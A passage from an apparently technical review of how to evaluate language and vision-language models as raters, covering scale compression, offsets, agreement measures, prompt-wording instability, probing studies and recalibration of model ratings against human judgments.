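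Errors toward the middle can occur without compression. On a scale from 0 to 5, any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 or a 5 must be toward the middle. Model H above also overrates the lowest street and underrates the highest, although its readings spread as widely as people's. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with their trained image model and found that GPT-5 erred toward the middle on 34.0% of drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. GPT-5's errors were larger on average, which may explain part of this difference, but 0s and 5s were also much rarer in every language model's scores than in the reference scores.

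Stretching the scores cannot fully correct them, because GPT-5 gave the same score to drawings that deserved different ones. It gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt reduced the mean absolute error to 0.56 and raised the share of correct 5s from 22% to 52%. The examples helped much less at the low end, where the share of correct 0s rose from 35% to 41%.

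For screening, Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 3 or lower as impaired. The next table shows how often the models put a drawing on the same side of this threshold as the reference score:

| | Mean absolute error | Correct among drawings scored 0–3 | Correct among drawings scored 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 99% | 28% |
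| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5.4's mean absolute error was only 0.08 points larger than GPT-5's, but it wrongly flagged 55% of the good drawings, compared with 19% for GPT-5. Average error is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will perform at a particular threshold.

Scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 changes no screening result under the threshold Zhang and colleagues use, although they argue that errors at the ends of the scale matter most for screening. The false alarms come from drawings that should score 4 or 5 but receive a 3 or lower. Errors at the ends matter more for following a patient over time, because a decline from 1 to 0 may not show up.

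Models can also avoid just one end of the scale. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, had five American and five Chinese annotators rate 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings from 1 to 5. The questions asked for judgments that culture can influence, such as how good a meal from a convenience store looks. Six models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, rated the same images. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. On the 213 items where the American consensus was 2 or lower, they scored 2 or lower only 10% to 24% of the time.

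The American annotators agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's α was 0.86), as did the Chinese annotators (0.74), but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The models' mean absolute error was 1.37 against the American ratings and 1.03 against the Chinese ones. On images of Chinese subjects, the difference was larger, with errors of 1.83 and 0.94.

Much of the gap in these figures arises because the models rarely give low scores, rather than because they have Chinese tastes. On average, Americans rated the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese annotators rated the American images 0.85 points lower. The models rated the American images 0.16 points higher, so they hardly distinguished between the two. A model that gives nearly everything a fairly high score will be closer to whichever group gives higher scores, and for the Chinese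 images that was the Chinese group.

Lee and colleagues argue that a real cultural lean remains, because five of the six models stayed closer to the Chinese ratings of Chinese images even when told to answer as Americans. But this instruction raised the share of low scores on the 213 items to only 22–27%. Since the models still underused the low end of the scale, compression could also explain much of the remaining lean.

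Lee and colleagues also chose many of the items to split the two groups, which partly explains the size of the disagreement. Ten annotators aged 24 to 30 are too few to represent two countries.

When two groups disagree this much, even how well a model orders the items depends on which group's ratings it is compared with. Because the correlation between the groups is −0.12, no set of readings can have a Pearson's correlation above √[(1 − 0.12)/2] = 0.66 with both. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group separately, which is better than averaging the two groups' ratings, since the average would represent neither group's view.

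### Measures that register scale errors

Two common measures show scale errors that a rank correlation misses. The first is the limits of agreement, named after the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman. If sₑ is the standard deviation of the errors, the limits are:

b − 1.96sₑ and b + 1.96sₑ

If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between the limits. For Qwen2.5-VL's imagery ratings, the limits are −2.4 and +3.1 points with a white image, and −1.0 and +3.7 with a photograph. The photographs narrow the range but shift it upward. Both ranges are too wide to rate individual words reliably on a seven-point scale.

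Bland and Altman also recommend plotting each error against the average of the two ratings. An offset raises or lowers all the points together, while compression makes them slope downward. A single pair of limits of agreement can hide that slope. When words appeared beside the white image, Qwen2.5-VL's average bias was +0.33, but it overrated low-imagery words by 1.51 points and underrated high-imagery words by 0.78.

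The second measure is the concordance correlation, introduced by the statistician Lawrence Lin. With m̄ and h̄ as the mean reading and the mean human rating, it is:

ρ_c = 2r sₘsₕ / [sₘ² + sₕ² + (m̄ − h̄)²] = 1 − MSE / [sₘ² + sₕ² + (m̄ − h̄)²]

The denominator is the MSE one would expect from pairing the readings with the human ratings at random. The concordance correlation is therefore 1 when every reading equals the human rating and 0 when the readings do no better than random pairing. An offset or a compressed scale lowers it even if the order is perfect. The three invented models compare as follows:

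| | Model F (offset) | Model G (compressed) | Model H (wrong order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Limits of agreement | +2.0 and +2.0 | −2.2 and +2.2 | −3.9 and +3.9 |
| Concordance correlation | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The limits are in points on the scale, so they are easier to judge against a particular use. They also show that Model F makes the same error every time. The concordance correlation is convenient for comparing models on the same items, but it doesn't reveal the type of error. It also falls when the items are more alike, as does the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which usually has a similar value. A study that reports the concordance correlation should therefore also report the three parts of the squared error.

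### Matching the measure to the use

Different uses call for different measures:

| Use | What has to be right | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the worst ten streets | Order near the bottom | How many of people's worst ten the model finds |
| Reporting an average level | Average bias | Mean signed error |
| Measuring the gap between two groups | Scale use, and the same bias in both groups | Error in the gap |
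| Flagging streets below a fixed score, or diagnosing patients | Level near the threshold | Share of correct decisions on each side |
| Measuring change over time | Scale use, and the same bias at both times | Error in the change |

Choosing the ten worst streets only requires putting them in the right order, but a good overall correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice, because it can come mostly from telling very different items apart. When words were shown beside photographs, Gemma 3's imagery ratings had a Spearman's correlation of 0.41 with people's ratings across all words but only 0.04 among the high-imagery words, so the model would be nearly useless for picking the ten words that are easiest to picture. Correlations usually drop when the items cover a narrower range, but a researcher who wants only the extreme items has to work within such a range.

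If a model orders items well but scores them too high or too low, the researcher can choose a new threshold for it using a sample that people have also rated. Model F would need a threshold two points higher. This works only while the model's offset stays the same, and it cannot separate items that fall on opposite sides of the human threshold but get the same score from the model.

A constant offset cancels out when you measure change over time, as it does when you measure a context shift, but compression makes the change look smaller. If people's rating of a street rises from 4 to 6, Model G's rating rises only from 4.5 to 5.5, so it records half the improvement.

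An offset can also distort the order if it differs between items. Qwen2.5-VL rated words one point higher on average beside photographs than beside a white image. If a researcher showed it photographs for only half of the words and then ranked all the words together, many would move up the list just because they came with a photograph.

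## How can a good average hide drift?

A change of context can reduce a model's average error even when nearly half of its ratings get worse. Averages over prompts or conditions can mislead in similar ways.

### Opposite errors in different groups

InternVL3's concreteness ratings in the word study by Jiang and colleagues are a good example. A word counts as abstract if people rated it below 3 on the five-point scale and as concrete otherwise. The next table shows the model's errors with no image and with a matched ImageNet photograph:

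| | Words | Mean signed error, no image → photo | RMSE, no image → photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,082 | −0.31 → −0.01 | 0.883 → 0.799 |
| Abstract | 954 | +0.45 → +0.68 | 0.600 → 0.837 |
| Concrete | 1,128 | −0.96 → −0.59 | 1.066 → 0.766 |

The first row suggests that photographs made the model more accurate and removed its bias. But beside photographs, InternVL3 rated abstract words 0.68 points too high and concrete words 0.59 points too low, and the two errors cancel:

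(954 × 0.68 − 1,128 × 0.59) / 2,082 = (649 − 666) / 2,082 = −0.01

Squared errors can't cancel, but their average can still improve while one group gets worse. Adding a photograph raised the contribution of abstract words to the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.32, but lowered that of concrete words from 0.62 to 0.32, so the total fell.

The photographs raised the model's ratings by 0.23 points for abstract words and 0.37 for concrete ones. This moved the ratings of concrete words closer to the human ratings and those of abstract words further away, so the overall bias of almost zero depends on the mix of words. If 80% of the words were abstract, the same errors of +0.68 points for abstract words and −0.59 for concrete ones would give an overall bias of 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 0.59 = +0.43 points.

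A compressed scale alone would produce opposite errors in the groups, because the human ratings define them. But this can't explain why the errors on the abstract words got worse, since each group contains the same words in both contexts.

In all five other models, adding a photograph also reduced RMSE for one group of words and increased it for the other. The error rose for abstract words in Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and rose slightly for concrete words in LLaVA 1.5 and Pixtral. Yet overall RMSE fell in four of the five models.

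### Items that switch between right and wrong

With labels, accuracy hides switches that cancel out. Let a be the share of items that switch from right to wrong, b the share that switch from wrong to right, and c the share that switch from one wrong answer to another. Then:

- Change in accuracy = b − a
- Share of answers that changed = a + b + c

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, found that rewording a question can change many more answers than the change in accuracy suggests. They asked four open VLMs to classify mammograms by breast density and by BI-RADS category, which radiologists use to report how suspicious a finding is. They then replaced specialist terms in the question with general ones, such as "mammogram" with "image". Accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +1.8 percentage points, but 5–22% of the BI-RADS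 answers and 3–38% of the density answers changed. For InternVL3, 37.6% of the density answers changed while accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Most of the changes in the study were from one wrong answer to another, so they did not affect accuracy.

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar result when they paraphrased multiple-choice questions about tissue slides for three VLMs and a text-only model. None of the four showed a detectable change in accuracy, but 8–23% of the answers changed.

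Switches can also have a consistent direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that irrelevant text usually made multimodal models answer "yes" less often. Accuracy generally fell as well, but it need not. In an invented example, a model looks for litter in 100 photographs, of which 50 show some:

| | "Yes" when there is litter | "Yes" when there is none | Accuracy | Estimated share with litter |
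|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without irrelevant text | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 50% |
| With irrelevant text | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80% | 40% |

A researcher who checked only accuracy would see no drift, although the estimated amount of litter fell by a fifth.

### Best-case and worst-case scores

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured switches in both directions for eight open text-only models. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, and language models wrote about 20 rewordings per problem and checked that the correct answer stayed the same. Each model then gets three scores:

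- **Reported:** the share of problems it solves in the original wording.
- **Best case:** the share it solves in at least one wording, including the original.
- **Worst case:** the share it solves in every wording.

The best case is the reported score plus the problems gained through rewording, and the worst case is the reported score minus the problems lost. Two of the results, in percent, were:

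| | Worst case | Reported | Best case | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, school maths (GSM8K) | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 | 55.2 | 5.8 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, harder maths (MATH-Hard) | 3.4 | 43.8 | 85.8 | 40.4 | 42.0 |

Granite's gains exceeded its losses by only 1.6 points, although 82.4% of the problems switched under at least one rewording. Across all models and benchmarks, the average gap between the best and worst cases was 74.7 points.

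These ranges are less alarming than they look, because the worst case counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all of its roughly 21 versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 21 only 0.95²¹ = 34% of the time. Phi-4's worst case of 38.2% is therefore compatible with an accuracy of about 95% on each wording. The range also grows with the number of rewordings, so it isn't comparable between studies that use different numbers of them.

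Across the full set of rewordings, 67.2% of problems switched at least once. One randomly chosen rewording switched 30% of these, or about one problem in five overall. The one-in-five figure is more useful to a researcher who plans to use only one rewording.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording, since these models stop solving far more problems than they start solving when the wording changes. Much of that imbalance arises because a model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most five percentage points.

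Nobody checked the rewordings by hand, so some may have changed the problem. The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when problems were broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when whitespace was added. The whitespace result is better evidence of instability because extra spaces can hardly change a problem's meaning.

### Separating switches from chance

Some answers change even when the input stays the same, so a count of switches should allow for chance. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did this for eight language models, using only text questions. They put long strings of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions and asked each question 20 times with such a string and 20 times without. Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i. They report three figures:

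- **Average change,** (1/n) Σ Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel.
- **Average size of the change,** (1/n) Σ |Δᵢ|, in which they don't.
- **Worst-tenth loss,** the average fall in accuracy among the 10% of questions that lost most.

The last two are above zero even if the made-up words have no effect. If a model gets a question right half of the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average through chance alone. To estimate this noise, the study repeatedly drew two groups of answers from those given without the made-up words and calculated the same figures for them. The next table gives the results after subtracting the noise, in percentage points:

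| | Average change | Average size of change | Worst-tenth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost the same average change, but DeepSeek's answers to individual questions changed twice as much as GPT-5.5's.

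The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another. Researchers therefore can't assume that the questions that are fragile in one model will be fragile in another.

### Conditions that differ greatly

Pooling very different conditions can inflate a correlation, just as pooling very different items can. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed people and models a picture of an object with an invented name, then an altered picture, and asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether both pictures could have that name. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings of 800 pairs.

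The pictures had seven kinds of alteration, such as a missing part, a new texture or a different background, at eight strengths each. Averaging the ratings for each kind and strength gives 56 points on which to compare people with a model. The table shows Spearman's correlations for two of the five models:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 points | 0.915 | 0.905 |
| Median of the seven kinds, calculated separately | 0.929 | 0.667 |
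| Shape deformation only (8 points) | 0.717 | 0.395 |
| Background only (8 points) | 0.248 | −0.253 |

The two models appear to match human ratings equally well over all 56 points, but Gemini's agreement with people is much weaker within most kinds of alteration. Removing parts of an object greatly lowered both human and model ratings, while changing its colour had much less effect on either. A model can therefore reach a high overall correlation just by giving lower ratings to the kinds of alteration that people also rate lower.

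Pooling also mixes alterations that should affect the answer, such as removing part of the object, with a new background, which shouldn't affect it because it changes only the context. Only eight of the 56 points concern the background, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how the models handle incidental context.

The low background correlations are weak evidence of a fault, because each is calculated from only eight points. An approximate 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.248 runs from −0.6 to +0.8. Changing the background also had almost no effect on the models' ratings, which is the right response if the object is still the same, so each correlation depends on the order of eight nearly equal averages. Comparing the models' shifts with people's, in scale points, would better show whether they react to backgrounds in the same way.

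Leaving out one kind of alteration at a time doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini's correlation stays between 0.899 and 0.925 whichever kind is dropped, because the remaining six still differ greatly. The overall correlation also hides a difference in level between the models' ratings and people's. When an object had lost several parts or its shape was badly deformed, people's average ratings fell below 3, but most models gave ratings between 4 and 6.

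### What averaging over prompts removes

Researchers often put a question in several wordings and average the answers so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the gain in precision. Without the terms for models, temperature and repeated runs, the variance of an average over N items and V wordings is:

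Variance = I/N + W/V + X/(NV)

I is the variance between items, W is the variance between wordings in the overall level of the answers, and X is the variance from wordings that raise the ratings of some items and lower those of others. More items reduce the first and last terms, but only more wordings reduce W/V.

Suppose the standard deviations behind I, W and X are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5 points, and every wording also makes the ratings 0.5 points too high. The formula leaves out this shared bias, so the total error is √(0.5² + variance):

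| Items | Wordings | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

Using ten times as many items makes almost no difference, while using 20 wordings cuts the standard error by about three quarters. But the total error can't fall below the shared bias of 0.5 points.

A researcher who used one wording and calculated the standard error from the spread across 1,000 items would get √[(1.44 + 0.25)/1,000] = 0.04 instead of 0.30. Messing found that uncertainty was similarly understated when models judged pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 pairs, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge model and one prompt contained the average across all the study's judges and prompts only 78% of the time. This comparison would not detect a bias that all the judges and prompts shared.

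InternVL3 overestimated the concreteness of abstract words by 0.68 points even after averaging over five wordings. All five came with a photograph and ended by asking for a bare number, so averaging could not remove an effect of either. Jiang and colleagues also note that averaging can hide how individual prompts behave. If ratings of abstract words were 0.2 points too high with three wordings and 1.4 points too high with the other two, the average error would also be 0.68 points, but dropping those two wordings would remove most of the bias.

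The benefit of averaging over wordings also depends on which wordings the researcher includes. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in average accuracy. That figure excludes a prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. In a separate safety test, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge model for 43.8%, so averaging over wordings would have helped very little.

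Averaging over models has similar limits. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared scores from seven providers' models and found that only 34.4% of the variation came from differences between the texts. An average over providers is more reliable only if the models have enough in common and their individual deviations partly cancel out. Averaging would not remove a bias shared by every model, and because the models would agree with each other, only a comparison with human ratings or another outside standard could reveal it.

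## Why does context pull the answer, and what reduces the pull?

A VLM processes the picture and the question as one sequence, and nothing in its architecture marks the picture as irrelevant. Any ability to ignore a picture has to come from training. Researchers can try to strengthen that ability with instructions, change how they ask the question, or correct the ratings afterwards, but none works for every item and most have drawbacks.

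### From picture to rating

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called a vector. A VLM also has an image encoder, which cuts the picture into small patches and computes vectors that describe them. Another component converts these into vectors as long as the text vectors. In the models that Shalankin tested, every text or image token becomes a vector of 2,560 numbers.

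The model passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers, of which Shalankin's models have between 33 and 43. In each layer, a token's vector takes in information from other tokens in proportions called attention weights. In standard attention, the weight that token i gives to token j is:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The model calculates the score sᵢⱼ from the contents of tokens i and j, and the sum covers every token that i can draw on. An exponential is always positive, so every image token among them gets a weight above zero. Small weights also add up, so 300 image tokens with a weight of 0.0005 each supply 15% of the total. The model uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for each possible next token, such as "3" or "5".

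Special markers show where the picture begins and ends, but not whether the question is about it. A model can learn to give a picture little weight when the text indicates that it should. But most training examples that include a picture probably ask about the picture, so few of them train the model to ignore it.

### What the hidden states contain

Hidden states are the vectors a model computes between its input and its answer. Jiang and colleagues used *probing* to test how much information Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states contain about a word's concreteness or imagery. They averaged the hidden states in each layer, trained a simple regression to predict the human rating from them, and tested the regression on words it was not trained on. Accurate predictions mean that the hidden states contain information about the property.

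Without a picture, the predictions improved from layer to layer and then levelled off. A white image or random noise hardly changed this, but a retrieved photograph made the predictions from text tokens worse. Image tokens alone predicted the ratings poorly.

This result does not explain why photographs raise the model's ratings. The probe used a separate regression for each context, which would absorb a constant offset, so it can't detect an overall rise. The model's imagery ratings also matched the human ranking better with photographs than with the white image, even though the hidden states predicted human ratings less well with photographs. The model therefore doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can extract when it answers.

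Jiang and colleagues also used *canonical correlation analysis* to compare the final-layer hidden states for the same words in two contexts. This method finds a weighted sum of the features in each context so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the words, then repeats the search for further pairs of sums. High correlations mean that the words differ from one another in similar ways in both contexts. The correlations were high between no image and a white or noise image. They were much lower between no image and a photograph, and the last few were close to zero.

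Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the white image is the same for every word while the photographs vary. A photograph of a piano adds visual detail to the hidden states even if the model handles the word perfectly. The analysis also kept only the ten main directions of variation in each context, so it could have missed information about the word that lies outside them.

### Tracing one answer to its inputs

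For the word "nature", Jiang and colleagues traced Qwen2.5-VL's concreteness rating back to individual tokens with a method called *integrated gradients*. It starts from a neutral input, here a black image and blank text, and moves to the real input in small steps. At each step it measures how strongly the score for the model's answer responds to a small change in each token:

attribution = (real value − neutral value) × average response along the way

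Summing this over the numbers in a token's vector gives the token's attribution. The image's share is the total size of its tokens' attributions, as a percentage of the total for all tokens. People rated "nature" at 2.92.

| | Image's share | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| White image | 0.2% | 3 |
| Noise | 4.5% | 3 |
| ImageNet photograph | 7.8% | 5 |
| Wikimedia photograph | 9.9% | 5 |

The image's share of the attribution and the error rose together, but noise raised that share to 4.5% without changing the answer, and text still accounted for more than 90% when the answer was 5. Testing one word with one prompt wording can't show that a larger image share generally causes a larger error. But the photographs must have caused the answer to change from 3 to 5, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same and the model always gave its most probable answer.

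### Where printed numbers become readable

In the experiment with numbers printed on street photographs, Shalankin probed five models. One probe identified which of the six numbers was on the photograph. Another predicted the score that the model itself gave to photographs without a number. Shalankin calls this score visual quality.

| | Printed number fully readable | Score partly readable | Score most readable |
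|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | Layer 12 | Layer 4 | Layer 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Layer 14 | Layer 4 | Layer 21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Layer 12 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Layer 12 | Layer 1 | Layer 29 |
| Gemma-3-4b | Layer 34 | Layer 1 | Layer 34 |

("Partly readable" means that the probe predicted more than half of the variation in scores. "Fully readable" means that its accuracy in identifying the number had stopped improving, at 99.9% or more.)

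In four of the five models, the number was fully readable several layers before the score was most readable. Shalankin reports this pattern for all five, but in Gemma-3-4b both happened at layer 34. In both Gemma models, the score was also partly readable in layer 1, before the probe could reliably identify the number, so the results don't show that the models process the number first and score the street afterwards.

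How accurately a probe can read the number from a model's hidden states also doesn't show how far the number pulls the rating. The probe identified the number almost perfectly in Gemma-4-E4B, yet this model's ratings moved least. The layer results are therefore correlational. Printing different numbers on the same photograph gives causal evidence that the number affects the rating. To show that a particular layer contributes to this effect, researchers would have to alter its hidden states and check whether the ratings change. Shalankin proposes this as a next step and describes a similar experiment by Steinberg and Gal (2026), in which removing the signal for printed text improved models' counting by up to 6.9 percentage points.

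### Telling the model to ignore the picture

The simplest remedy is to leave out the picture when the question doesn't need one. When it does, researchers can at least make the incidental features of the images alike. For example, Tan found that camera differences in crowdsourced street images led to false reports of physical change unless both images were rendered through a common virtual camera.

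If an irrelevant picture has to stay, researchers can tell the model to ignore it. Jiang and colleagues tested five such instructions on Qwen2.5-VL, adding each one to their usual questions. The table lists paraphrases of the instructions and how much each one changed the mean absolute error when the irrelevant pictures were ImageNet photographs. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Instruction | Abstract words | Concrete words | Low-imagery words | High-imagery words |
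|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The image may be irrelevant, so rate only the word | −0.10 | +0.24 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| 2. Ignore unrelated visual details | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| 3. Use the image only if it helps | −0.03 | +0.13 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| 4. Don't let irrelevant image content influence the rating | −0.04 | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| 5. If image and word seem mismatched, prioritise the word | −0.35 | +0.38 | −0.39 | −0.05 |

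Instructions 1 and 4 ask for nearly the same thing, but instruction 1 reduced the error on low-imagery words by 0.37 points and instruction 4 increased it by 0.17, so the remedy is also sensitive to wording. All five instructions increased the overall error for concreteness, because they added more error on concrete words than they removed on abstract ones.

The instructions may have worked even though they made the ratings of concrete words less accurate. Without a picture, Qwen2.5-VL rated abstract words 0.60 points too high on average and concrete words 1.01 points too low. Photographs raised the ratings, which changed these mean errors to +0.95 and −0.61. An instruction that made the model ignore the photographs completely would lower the ratings again, by 0.35 points for abstract words and 0.40 for concrete ones. This would reduce the error for abstract words and increase it for concrete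 ones by about as much as instruction 5 did.

So instruction 5 may have worked as intended and revealed that the model underrates concrete words. But an instruction that lowered every rating would produce similar figures. Comparing each word's rating under the instruction with its rating without a picture would help distinguish these explanations.

Asking the model to reason step by step does not reliably reduce the pull either. In Shalankin's experiment, the average score for unlabelled photographs differed by 0.70 points between two configurations when the model answered directly, but by only 0.03 when it reasoned first. But in both modes, the ratings substantially followed the printed numbers.

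### Asking several questions

Researchers can also split a broad judgment into smaller ones. In *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?*, Wang, Hagen and colleagues (2026) had VLMs use street-view images to rate wheelchair access at 407 places on a university campus. They compared the ratings with GPS measurements of how long a wheelchair stayed at each place. Longer stays can mean obstacles, so good access ratings should correlate negatively with length of stay.

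With ten questions instead of one, the correlation strengthened from −0.21 to −0.54 for InternVL3-78B and from −0.27 to −0.47 for Qwen3-VL-32B. But the ten-question version also used retrieved accessibility guidelines and expert advice. If the single-question version did not, some of the gain comes from this material. In another comparison, adding the material alone strengthened InternVL3-78B's correlation from −0.40 to −0.54. The reference is also imperfect, because a wheelchair may stop at a traffic light, and because a researcher pushed the wheelchair with an able-bodied participant in it.

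An older study, *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* (Driessen, Dodou and colleagues, 2024), combined answers to several questions into one score, as a psychological questionnaire does. It used 24 prompts about stress, difficulty, comfort and similar matters to have OpenAI's GPT-4V judge 210 photographs taken from a moving car. About 650 people had each rated the risk in these photographs.

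The combined score correlated with the human ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.70 for a direct question about risk. The best single question, about the driver's confidence, correlated almost as strongly, at −0.76 (negative because high confidence means low risk). But a question about the risk to pedestrians correlated at only 0.13, and without human ratings a researcher could hardly have known which question would work.

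Other photographs in the prompt also helped. When GPT-4V saw one photograph at a time, it answered "20" on the 0–100 scale in 73.7% of cases, and the correlation was only 0.38. With four photographs per prompt, it answered "20" in 17.9% of cases. The extra photographs gave the model something to compare with, but they also introduced a new context effect, in which the first photograph often got the lowest score. Driessen and colleagues therefore varied the order and repeated the prompts many times. One set of 11,471 prompts cost $287. They also standardised the scores within each group of four, so the results show which photographs look riskier but not how risky they look on the original scale.

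Neither study tested whether several questions reduce the effect of incidental context. Tan put several questions in one prompt and found that much of the shift in scores between two photographs of an unchanged street came from the scoring, and the rest from the photographs. The part that came from the scoring averaged out over different question orders.

### Using more of the scale

If a model's ratings bunch together, researchers can ask it to spread them out. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had GPT-4o rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. Its ratings were mostly low compared with people's, so the researchers tried a second prompt that told it to use the full range and to place most ratings near the middle.

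The ratings spread out but still differed from the human distribution. The correlation between the ratings from the two prompts was 0.92, so the new prompt mainly changed how the model used the scale, not which pairs it rated as more similar. Telling the model where most ratings should fall is also risky, because it may comply even when most of the items are dissimilar.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, can also reduce bunching. If P(s) is the probability of score s, the weighted score is Σ s·P(s) / Σ P(s). A model that gives 60% to "6" and 40% to "7" would then score 6.4 instead of 6. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found that this generally improved the scoring of political texts. It helped little when a model put nearly all its probability on one number, as Llama-3.3-70B often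 did. Users also can't get the full set of probabilities from many proprietary models.

### Comparing items in pairs

Asking which of two items is safer or more negative avoids the numerical scale altogether. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. If items i and j have scores zᵢ and zⱼ, the probability of choosing i is:

P(i over j) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ)]

An item that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and the method can't measure an absolute level.

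Licht and colleagues found that comparing texts in pairs worked better than using unweighted scores, but probability-weighted scores ordered the texts at least as well as pairwise comparison did. For Qwen-2.5-72B with five examples in the prompt, Spearman's correlations with the human scores on three datasets were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for pairwise comparison, and 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for weighted scores. Pairwise comparison had the lower RMSE on two of the three datasets, but it may have had an advantage because the human scores also came from pairs.

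Comparing every pair among 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons. In practice, a sample of pairs is enough. The human data for 935 campaign advertisements contained 9,489 comparisons, but making that many with a model still takes about ten times as many requests as scoring each advertisement once.

Judging items in pairs can also increase the pull of irrelevant features. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open language models judge two answers to the same request, then made the losing answer more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when the models compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. A small influence can reverse a choice between two similar items, but it may shift separate scores slightly without changing their order.

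Both studies used only text, but the distinction probably also matters for pictures. When a model compares two photographs, a sentence about the purpose of the study applies to both, so its effect may cancel out, but a number printed on only one of them could decide the choice.

### Fitting ratings to the human scale

Recalibration corrects the ratings after the model has answered. Researchers collect human ratings for a sample of items, fit a function from the model's ratings to the human ones, and apply it to the model's ratings of the remaining items. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes this as a lightweight mapping that leaves the model unchanged.

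The simplest function subtracts the average bias, but bias often varies along the scale. Hong and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1's estimates of baseball fans' ratings were 0.96 points too low on average, but 1.20 points too high for fans who had given 0 to 2. Adding 0.96 to every estimate would remove the average bias but increase the overestimate for these fans to 2.16 points.

A line can also correct for compression. With m̄ and h̄ as the average model and human ratings, a reading m becomes:

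g(m) = h̄ + k(m − m̄)

Two choices for the slope k are common. Least squares uses k = r·sₕ/sₘ, which minimises the squared error but gives the corrected ratings a standard deviation of only r·sₕ. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) also considers matching the human mean and standard deviation, using k = sₕ/sₘ. This restores the human spread but increases the mean squared error, from 0.64sₕ² to 0.80sₕ² if r is 0.6.

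If the relationship isn't a straight line, isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted such curves to 300 scores from a panel of medical experts. This removed the average offset but compressed the range, because the curves raised all the scores while the maximum stayed at 5.

### Recalibration in a new context

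A correction fitted in one context can be wrong in another. Jiang and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-VL's imagery ratings show this clearly, because the average bias was one point higher beside photographs than beside a white image. A researcher would therefore subtract a different amount depending on the context of the sample:

| Correction | Bias, white image | RMSE, white image | Bias, photographs | RMSE, photographs |
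|---|---|---|---|---|
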